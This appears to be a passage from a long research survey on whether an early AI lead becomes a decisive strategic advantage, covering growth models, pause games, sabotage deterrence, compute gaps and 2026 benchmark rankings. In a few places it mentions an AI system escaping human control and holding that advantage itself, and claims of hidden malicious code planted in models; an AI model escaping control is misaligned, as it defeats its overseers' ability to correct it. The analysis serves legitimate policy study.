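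A single company would be easier to coordinate than a country, because once it has a monopoly on the best AI, it has no domestic competitors to restrain. In Davidson's example, however, the company has only nine months before a rival matches its AI. It acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world in time, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson had estimated that capital would double about once a year just after AI reached human level. At that rate, the company would be nearly eight years too late. He later decided that the relevant AI was the much stronger kind that would exist after an intelligence explosion, and that the company's chances were better than he had thought, though still not good.

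Even a leader that had outgrown the rest of the world might not stay ahead, because it would eventually run out of new technologies to discover and the others would catch up. Davidson thinks it could keep its advantage by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so nearly all of that energy is in space. A country that produced 90 per cent of world output and claimed 90 per cent of the solar system would keep that share after its technological lead had gone. It would again be making this decision late, after it had already pulled far ahead.

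### How large a lead has to be

Much of the argument so far has assumed that an actor can gain a long enough lead, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt in *Against racing to AGI*. Like IAPS, they think that the size of the gap may matter more than who reaches a certain level first. For example, if capabilities came in numbered levels, an actor at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. Military strength may also depend largely on having huge numbers of weapons such as drones, which better AI cannot produce quickly while robots remain poor.

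They give several reasons why so large a lead would be hard to get. If each further increase in compute and data brings a smaller improvement, the leader has to work harder for each step than its followers do. Followers can also distil the leader's models, and states can steal them outright. On a scale of five security levels, where the highest means holding off the most determined efforts of a powerful state, AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 in 2025. Reaching level 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months. But a theft closes the gap only until the leader improves its model, so to keep up, the thief would have to keep stealing or be able to improve the stolen model on its own. Rivals could also resort to sabotage or military attack.

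Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of this is conclusive, since AI might help companies secure their models, and better algorithms might produce large leads even if more compute did not. They also argue that an intelligence explosion might not give a country a decisive strategic advantage even if it quickly opened up a large gap, because the country would need to control its AI, and very fast progress makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason to doubt that a government would end up with the advantage, but an AI system that escaped control could still hold it.

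### How fast followers can copy

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that technology spreads at human speed. If one country's progress became 100 times as fast, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to reverse-engineer its products, which would be obsolete by then. Spying would also get harder, because few if any people at a company staffed by AI systems would know the important secrets.

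Davidson answered that the followers would have AI as well. If AI made it 100 times faster to design something from scratch, he saw no reason it wouldn't also speed up designing the same thing with a working example to study. Kokotajlo was imagining one country with superintelligence and human engineers everywhere else, whereas Davidson was imagining countries with their own AI or access to the leader's.

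The difference matters a great deal. Suppose that copying a technology normally takes $c$ years, that the leader's progress is $p$ times as fast as usual, and that AI makes the followers' copying $s$ times as fast. Copying then takes $c/s$ years, during which the leader makes this many years of ordinary progress:

$$g = \frac{c\,p}{s}$$

If copying a technology normally takes a year and the leader advances 100 times as fast as normal, followers without AI are 100 years of normal progress behind by the time they finish copying. With AI that makes their copying 10 times as fast, they are 10 years behind, well short of the 30 years that Kokotajlo thought was enough for world conquest. But if copying normally takes four years, as it took the Soviet Union to copy the atomic bomb even with spies, followers with the same AI are 40 years behind. Whether followers with AI much worse than the leader's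 can stay close enough to resist may therefore depend on how hard the technology is to copy.

Kokotajlo expected the followers' AI to be too weak for them to catch up. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, a project six months behind still lacks AI that matches the best human researchers when the leader's AI research is already running at 100 times normal speed. Davidson calculated that a six-month lead could then be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He accepted that if Germany had to rely on Chinese AI six months behind the American frontier, it might well be too slow to catch up.

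But he thought the intelligence explosion would run out of easy improvements, after which the followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. Building robots and factories might take years longer. A company like ASML could also refuse to help the leader, wait six months and work with the leader's rival. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff or hack it. He also said that by the time the others caught up in AI, the leader would have more than half of the world's useful industry.

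Whether an early lead in AI grows or fades depends on how fast factories can multiply. Suppose a country has a six-month lead and a quarter of the world's industrial capital. To hold more than half by the end of that lead, it would need to double its capital about every four months, even if everyone else's stayed the same. If doubling took a year, it would have only about a third when the lead ran out, and the rest of the world could go on growing without it.

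## How late rivals can still change the result

A follower that can't outgrow the leader might still be able to stop it. It could cut the leader off from chips and customers, negotiate a pause for both of them, or sabotage the leader's data centres. If any of these would still work shortly before someone gains a decisive strategic advantage, an early lead does much less to determine the outcome than it seems to.

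### When a gap widens by itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AGI turns into lasting economic dominance. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time without a large outside shock. Like Davidson's argument about outgrowing the world, Sytsma's argument is about wealth rather than conquest, and it leaves open whether the richer side would dominate the other.

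The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, in which AI can do any work that people can. It tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap $x$ is how much better the leader's technology is, the deployment gap $z$ is how much more widely the leader uses AI, and the hardware gap $h$ is how much more equipment it has to run AI on. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means that the two sides are equal and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The gaps change as follows:

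$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \phi + \lambda_x x + \beta \min(z, h)$$

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \xi + \rho x + \lambda_z z - \tau \max(z - h,\, 0)$$

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \psi + \mu y + \lambda_h h$$

The constants $\phi$, $\xi$ and $\psi$ are the leader's head start, which lasts for some months and then fades. After that, the technology gap depends on its effect on itself, $\lambda_x$, and on how much the leader learns from using AI more widely than the follower, $\beta$. The effect $\lambda_x$ is negative if the follower catches up by copying and positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. The leader learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run.

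The deployment gap grows because better technology is more useful ($\rho$), and shrinks as the follower adopts AI too ($\lambda_z$, which is always negative). If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, the hardware limits its deployment ($\tau$). The hardware gap grows as the leader invests its extra income, where $y$ is the income gap and $\mu$ is how strongly income affects investment. It shrinks as the follower builds its own chip factories and data centres ($\lambda_h$).

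If hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen by themselves when

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by 20 per cent a year on their own, so the right-hand side is 0.04. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are equal, the gaps widen once both are above 0.2, because each gap then grows more from the other's effect than it shrinks on its own. The gaps can therefore widen without an intelligence explosion. If there is one, $\lambda_x$ is positive and the right-hand side is negative, so the gaps always widen.

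A shortage of hardware can protect the follower. The condition for the gaps to widen then becomes $\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$, so the result depends on how well the leader turns income into more hardware. In one of Sytsma's examples, every gap shrinks by 15 per cent a year on its own, $\beta$ is 0.2, $\rho$ is 0.4 and $\mu$ is 0.05. The gaps would widen if hardware were plentiful, since 0.08 is more than 0.0225, but they close when it is scarce, since 0.01 is less than 0.015. If the leader learns a great deal from deployment and reinvests heavily, however, the gaps can widen despite the shortage.

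Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different parameter values, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The two economies converged in about 20 per cent of runs, regardless of the head start. A longer head start mostly widened the gap in the runs that diverged. When investment responded quickly to higher productivity, the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 46 per cent of runs with a 3-month head start and 62 per cent with a 24-month one. If the two started out equally rich, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a gap that large. In the diverging runs that didn't reach this gap, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

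If the model is right about this, the length of a lead matters less than whether being ahead helps the leader get further ahead. A policy that extended the American lead from 3 months to 24 would then make an American victory larger but not much more likely, unless it also slowed China's copying or its investment in chips.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Nearly all the others depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two depended on learning from deployment alone.

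These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so they aren't forecasts. Sytsma drew each parameter evenly from a wide range, which for $\lambda_x$ was −0.3 to 0.5. Five eighths of the runs therefore had an intelligence explosion from the start, and all of those runs diverge. If the range had stopped at 0.1, only a quarter would have had one. Sytsma got the upper limit of 0.5 by assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the resulting lead survives copying. There was no evidence for the values of $\beta$ and $\rho$, so Sytsma let them vary between 0 and 1.

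### Acting once the leader is five times as rich

Sytsma then went back to the runs that had ended in a 100-fold gap and let the follower respond with one of two policies when the leader first became five times as rich as the follower. Full-stack denial combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and construction, which slows the leader's technological progress and makes its hardware harder to expand. Ecosystem containment uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

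| Policy | Strength | 100-fold gap prevented, with an intelligence explosion | 100-fold gap prevented, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in runs with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years in runs without one. The follower also has more time in runs without an explosion, because the leader takes longer to get 100 times ahead.

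Acting earlier helps most when there is an intelligence explosion. In those runs, strong denial prevents the 100-fold gap in only about a quarter of cases even if the follower acts early, and its success rate falls quickly as the leader pulls ahead. Without an explosion, strong denial works almost equally well over a range of early dates, while weaker versions lose some of their effect with delay. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than intensity. That seems right for the runs with an explosion, but in the others intensity matters a great deal, since strong denial at a five-fold gap succeeds three times as often as weak denial then.

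Late action may fail in the explosive runs partly because the policies are mild. Strong denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by 0.06, but $\lambda_x$ can be as high as 0.5, so the policy can end only weak explosions. No policy in the model shuts down the leader's data centres. The 92.8 per cent figure, meanwhile, comes from only about 80 runs and rests on the assumption that the follower has something it can deny the leader. If the leader is the United States, China could not cut it off from chipmaking machines unless some American allies changed sides.

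### A pause that gets harder to keep

The follower could also offer to stop if the leader stops. Gan models such a pause between two powers, one of them six months ahead. The follower's capability $F_B$ grows through its own research, at speed $a$, and by copying a fixed share $\delta$ of the gap between it and the leader's capability $F$ each month:

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

If the leader halts when the gap is $G$, and $a$ stays constant, the follower catches up in

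$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. For example, if the follower closes 13.2 per cent of the gap each month and at first makes 3.9 times as much progress by copying as by its own research, it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead. Gan took the six months and the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and worked out from them how much the follower must be copying. The 12 months is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a finding.

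During the pause, both sides stop improving their AI but continue safety research and keep adding compute. The gap in capability stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower that secretly resumed work would catch up, because it would have more chips. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months. A secret programme would need 12 months to catch the leader if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year later and 5.7 months if it began after two years. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would find it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

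To find out how long both governments would keep to the agreement, Gan gives each outcome a value. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each side, a successful secret breakout is worth 3.2, an open race is worth 1.0, and waiting while the other side advances is worth 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the result is an open race. When $p$ is the chance of this, a government has no reason to cheat if

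$$2.5 \geq 1.0\,p + 3.2\,(1-p)$$

which requires $p$ to be at least 32 per cent. As the time available for catching a cheat gets shorter, keeping the chance that high takes more intensive and more expensive monitoring. Neither government will pay more than 1.5 for it, which is the difference between restraint and an open race. The cost reaches this limit when the time left to respond falls to 6.9 months, so both governments have reason to cooperate only through month 18.9.

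That date depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents the agreement from beginning. If the leader needs two months to restart its research after an alarm, or if compute doubles every three months, the date moves to month 10.9. An agreement that also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader lasts until month 25.5. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost.

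The AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. According to Gan, the pause would need much cheaper monitoring, or some other help, to last that long. One solution would be to limit chips as well as research. The response time in the model shrinks only because compute grows, so freezing the follower's compute would stop it from shrinking.

Cheating might also be less useful than the game assumes. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. Cheating is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's programme.

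### Striking first

A rival that can't get an agreement might use force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence based on this threat. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks and in extreme cases with missiles aimed at data centres or power stations. The prospect of sabotage should deter states from making such a bid. They argue that great powers are already in this position by default, and that governments should try to make it more stable.

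Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, but sabotage of an AI project has to come before the project succeeds, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore threats. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) bases its case against an AI race on this difference. It argues that if the first country with superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, as people who want the United States to race usually claim, then China and Russia would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival and to attack it before it succeeds. They might expect to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons.

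Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such an attack:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- It might keep its progress secret. That would be hard with a project so large, because rivals could watch its electricity use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers.
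- Its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning. The race would then have to be very close, which would leave no time for safety.

The United States gains little from racing if China can keep up by stealing American research, but China has more reason to attack if it can't.

Katzke and Futerman think rivals would see a gradual bid for dominance coming and stop it long before it succeeded. This is more optimistic than Sytsma's results, in which the follower often acts too late. But Sytsma limits the follower to trade restrictions and similar policies, while the rivals Katzke and Futerman describe can use force, such as bombing a data centre.

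They conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. Gan's game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a successful breakout is worth more than restraint. Gan assumes that a lone secret programme has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If governments thought the chance was above 34 per cent, a breakout would be worth less than restraint (2.5), and they would have no reason to cheat on a partner who complied, as in a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also shows that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, depending on its capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the race is, though there seems to be little room for one at present.

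*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (AI Scenarios, December 2025) considers what happens if countries fail to coordinate and AI takes over most AI research. It gives three possible endings: one superpower dominates the world, a losing superpower starts a war to prevent this, or people lose control of AI. AI Scenarios' summary of the paper says that war becomes likely if progress is highly predictable or if rivals can easily see it, because at some point the countries that are behind realise that waiting will only make their position worse.

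The analysis assumes that the leader's advantage can only grow once AI does most of the research, which is doubtful if followers can keep copying. Smaller powers also have little hope under this analysis. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by withholding parts of the chip supply chain, but the superpowers could probably replace those parts within a few years. Countries with large nuclear arsenals could threaten to use them, but it would be unclear what would trigger their use, and there would be no smaller step to take first. A smaller country might therefore ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, avoids a war, keeps control of its AI and then respects its allies' independence.

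States have attacked weapons programmes before, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. But the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, even though China did not yet have a bomb. A rival that attacked American data centres would be attacking a country that already has nuclear weapons.

### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

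Oscar Delaney of IAPS divides the argument for deterrence into three claims and gives each a probability. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that it carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent. If it does so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 per cent. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China carries out this sabotage and the United States presses on, which may be the most dangerous outcome.

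Six months might not be enough for China to catch up. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind closes about two thirds of the gap if the leader makes no progress for six months. China would still be better able to resist, and could attack again.

China might not expect to lose its power, because its nuclear weapons could protect it even from a superintelligent opponent. Delaney notes that a country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable every missile would probably miss dozens. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that a decisive advantage requires reducing the likely harm from retaliation to a level the attacker would accept, which is technically very difficult. If the United States can't do this, it wouldn't have a decisive strategic advantage, and China would have less reason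 to attack. Influential people in China are also more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so China might notice the danger too late.

Even a frightened China might hesitate to attack, because it would fear retaliation and might hope to keep up by stealing the leader's models. It would also have to decide when to act, which is hard because AI research becomes automated gradually, unlike a nuclear strike, which is a single, unmistakable event. The United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time without ever giving China a clear reason to attack. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia, for example, doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft. China could also make its limits clearer by starting with small cyberattacks and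 escalating only if the United States ignored them.

The United States could reduce China's fear by promising not to use its advantage to overthrow other governments. But once it had the advantage, the usual international pressures would no longer hold it to this promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* looks at ways to make such promises more believable, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow, and designing hardware that keeps certain capabilities out of those systems. Delaney adds that the United States might lose more than it gained by disempowering China, even if it was certain to succeed, because it would lose trade and might lose cities to any surviving Chinese missiles.

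Sabotage might not make the United States stop. It could move its research to underground data centres or spread it over many sites, but that would take time and money, and compute is now concentrated in places that are fairly easy to attack. China might also claim to have hidden malicious code in American models, and the United States could not trust those models with military work until it had checked them. The American government might think that China was bluffing, or that giving in would look weak. It would have more reason to accept a deal if China offered to limit its own AI as well, and China might well offer that if it were frightened enough to attack.

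Other proposals avoid relying on threats of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that great powers restrain themselves, reassure one another and become more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand a rival's new AI-enabled weapons instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. If countries could do this, the arrival of very powerful AI in one of them would be much less decisive, because the others could still resist.

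### Whether foresight moves the juncture

If rivals can foresee a decisive strategic advantage and prevent it, the time when choices matter most may be shortly before it arrives. Suppose a rival thinks that the leader, if nobody interferes, has a probability $q$ of gaining the advantage and using it to dominate. An attack would prevent this with probability $s$. If being dominated would cost the rival $D$ and the attack would cost it $W$, including the risk of a wider war, then the attack is worthwhile when

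$$q\,s > \frac{W}{D}$$

Over time $q$ rises if the leader keeps making progress, while $s$ falls as the leader pulls ahead and protects its data centres. In an invented example, $q$ is 0.1 and $s$ is 0.8 five years before the advantage arrives, both are 0.5 a year before, and $q$ is 0.9 and $s$ is 0.1 a month before. The product $qs$ is then 0.08, 0.25 and 0.09. If the attack would harm the rival a fifth as much as being dominated would, it is worthwhile when $qs$ is above 0.2, which happens only at the middle date, so the juncture would be over before the advantage arrived.

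Whether a rival would attack depends a good deal on the method. If an attack would start a nuclear war half as bad for the rival as being dominated, it would not be worthwhile at any of the three dates, and the rival would let the leader gain the advantage. A deniable cyberattack that was only a twentieth as bad for the rival would be worthwhile at all three. Rivals might then sabotage the leader for years, and the risk would not be concentrated in a short period before the advantage arrived.

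Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A faster one might surprise it, while a slower one might not produce a decisive advantage. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, discusses whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. Ambiguity makes it harder for a rival to choose when to attack, because the clearest evidence of danger may come only when an attack is unlikely to work.

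How much a late attack could achieve also depends on earlier decisions. Delaney suggests that people who want deterrence to work should favour remote data centres, which rivals could sabotage with less loss of life, and security that is not quite strong enough to keep out foreign spies. Delaney suggests that people who want the United States to win should instead favour hardened, widely scattered sites. Companies and governments choose where and how to build years before anyone has to decide whether to attack. Similarly, in Gan's model, a government can respond to cheating late in a pause only if inspectors are already at work.

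Both sides can also make the decisive period come earlier. A leader that expects an attack next year has reason to hide its progress or hurry, and a rival that expects this has reason to attack sooner. The earlier the rival attacks, the weaker its evidence and the more likely it is to be wrong. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would make such attacks more likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, RAND's research suggests that the odds depend on what leaders believe about AI. Telling governments how powerful AI may become could therefore help them prepare, but could also give them a reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the possibility of a decisive advantage could be enough to set off an arms race. If that led to a war over data centres, the war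 could decide the future even if nobody would ever have gained the advantage.

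## What the record of compute and model rankings shows so far

Laboratories have trained hundreds of models with known or estimated amounts of compute, and testers rank the best ones every few weeks. These records let researchers check the early steps from chips to a decisive strategic advantage, though they cover only about four years. Up to December 2026, compute has predicted capability fairly well and American companies have stayed in the lead, but no single company has led for long.

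### Compute and capability

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and calculated its training compute from its size and the amount of text it learned from. They then estimated how much of the difference in scores came from compute, from the date and from the developer:

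$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the score, corrected for guessing, and $c$ is training compute. The term $\delta_t$ stands for techniques the whole field had by that date, $\nu_j$ for the developer's own techniques (its "secret sauce"), and $\varepsilon$ for anything specific to the model. The estimate of $\beta_c$ was 0.79, which means that ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent.

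At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The best model in the first year of the data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 per cent. The best in the last nine months, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 per cent and used about 5,000 times as much compute. Measured in log-odds, the left-hand side of the equation, the improvement breaks down like this:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
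|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Techniques shared across the field | +0.7 |
| The developer's own techniques | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute accounts for more than the whole improvement because GPT-4.5 made poor use of its compute by OpenAI's standards.

Among smaller models, technique mattered much more. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same score. Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as a typical small developer, while the Chinese company DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient. Even within one company, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as models near the bottom. The compute that major developers needed to reach a score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold over the period, so matching an old frontier model takes much less compute than building it did.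 Some of the technique may also be borrowed from stronger models, since Mertens and colleagues count the use of these "teacher" models as part of it.

The study has some weaknesses on the points that matter most for an AI race. Companies such as OpenAI don't publish the compute used for their largest models, so those figures are outside estimates. Compute was still the largest factor at the frontier when these estimates were left out. In the regression, OpenAI was about ten times as efficient as a small developer and Anthropic about nine times, but the margins of error are so wide that neither may have had any advantage. Compute also made less difference among the larger models of major developers, where ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by only 1.6.

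The study also leaves out reasoning models, which give a company with more chips a second advantage because they do extra computation while working on an answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. The model scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task.

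Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. But early chip policy could settle who wins only if better access were also nearly enough to win, and the rankings of companies suggest that it isn't.

### The leading laboratory

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held first place on the Intelligence Index at some point in 2026. In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led Anthropic's best model by only one point and Google's by two, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Google was four points ahead of Anthropic a month later. By August, Anthropic was first with Claude Opus 5. It was first again on 1 September with a newer model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs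 20% more* (2026).

Google had fallen far in the rankings by then. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 September that Google's best model ranked tenth, behind a new one from Meta, and that the company still hadn't released the flagship model it had promised for June. Four weeks later, Google was level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's new model scored 23 points higher than its previous model of that class.

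In late October Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests, so scores from before and after are not comparable. On 27 October Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's Argon with 50. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google took first place the next day with 59, although only selected users could try the model. Google kept the lead for three weeks at most. Anthropic regained first place in November with its next model, which scored 65 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. By 18 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second and Google's newest model was third with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

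The ranking of models also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. On the new Intelligence Index in October, six models each led at least one of the nine tests.

Being first in one month was therefore a poor guide to who would be first a few months later. Google makes its own AI chips, so a shortage of them probably doesn't explain its tenth place in September. Its compute may have helped it recover, since few companies could have released four models in seven weeks. But among companies with a great deal of compute, other things seem to decide the order, such as who finished a training run most recently.

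Laboratories have taken turns leading the rankings, which is evidence against the idea that today's leader will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. It is weaker evidence that the laboratories will stay this close. The top scores are a point or two apart, so a small improvement can change the order, but a company that found a way to pull far ahead could end this pattern at any time.

### The leading country

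American companies took all of those first places. The United States also has far more compute than China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to find the cooling equipment on each building, worked out from it how much power the chips inside could draw, and used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips those were.

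They estimated that the Horinger site has about as much computing capacity as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit for such comparisons. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 chips, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

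China could make up for smaller sites by building more of them, but it would need the chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, and that its flagship chip has a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's. The total computing power of Huawei's chips would then be about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

The gap between the models is much smaller. Many of China's best models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by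 a day each day until a better open model comes out.

Even 64 days is a little too long as a measure of China's lag. Artificial Analysis had already tested Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October, eight weeks after the American model it matched and before the weights were public.

Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones on the length of tasks they can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity, which matters more than most skills to a country that wants to resist an attack. These differences could be decisive, because in Bostrom's year-long takeoff a three-month lead is barely enough for the front-runner, while a seven-month lead would be comfortable.

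Harder tests also make the gap look wider. On the old version of the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader, but on the new one Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind. Most of the new index uses questions or answers that developers can't see. The gap may be wider because followers had tuned their models to the public tests, though the new tests are also harder. On a set of scientific research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent, but Kimi had the best score of any model on one of the coding tests.

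### Why a large compute gap goes with a small capability gap

Benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of compute. Suppose the leader scores 85 per cent on MMLU-Pro and a follower has a fourteenth of its compute, as Horinger has compared with Colossus 2. If their techniques are equally good, the estimates of Mertens and colleagues imply that the follower would score between about 70 and 77 per cent. The lower figure uses the average effect of compute across all 809 models, and the higher one uses the smaller effect found among major developers' large models.

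Rapid growth also turns large ratios into short delays. If a follower always has $1/k$ of the leader's compute, and compute (counting improvements in technique) grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

$$T = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

years. If $g$ is 10, a follower with a fourteenth of the compute is about 14 months behind. That is much less than a fourteenfold gap might suggest, but it is still several times the lag that Raschka measured. To be only three months behind, the follower would need more than half of the leader's compute.

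Chinese companies have more compute than Huawei alone can supply because they also use Nvidia chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article that cites the South China Morning Post, reports that foreign cloud services give China the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and will give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would equal about 750,000 H100s if they all performed like its 2026 flagship, or about 1.1 million if they performed like the chips at Horinger. So Chinese companies rent about as much compute abroad as Huawei makes in a year. They have also smuggled chips.

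Distillation probably explains much of the rest, and followers also benefit from the falling cost of reaching any given level. The formula assumes a follower needs as much compute as the leader did, apart from improvements they share, so it overstates the lag of a follower that can copy the leader.

Having chips isn't enough either. Amazon, which makes its own AI chips, released the best American open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. On 3 December, Ergo was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may not have put its best people or most of its compute into Ergo. If so, how a company uses its chips matters as well as how many it has.

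### What export controls have done

Export controls have clearly held back Chinese chips. The United States and its allies don't sell China the lithography machines that print the densest chips, and Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese companies to have their own until after 2030. Huawei's manufacturer therefore can't pack transistors as tightly as Nvidia's. Huawei compensates by making larger chips, which cost more and have more defects, and by connecting thousands of them, which slows communication between them. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

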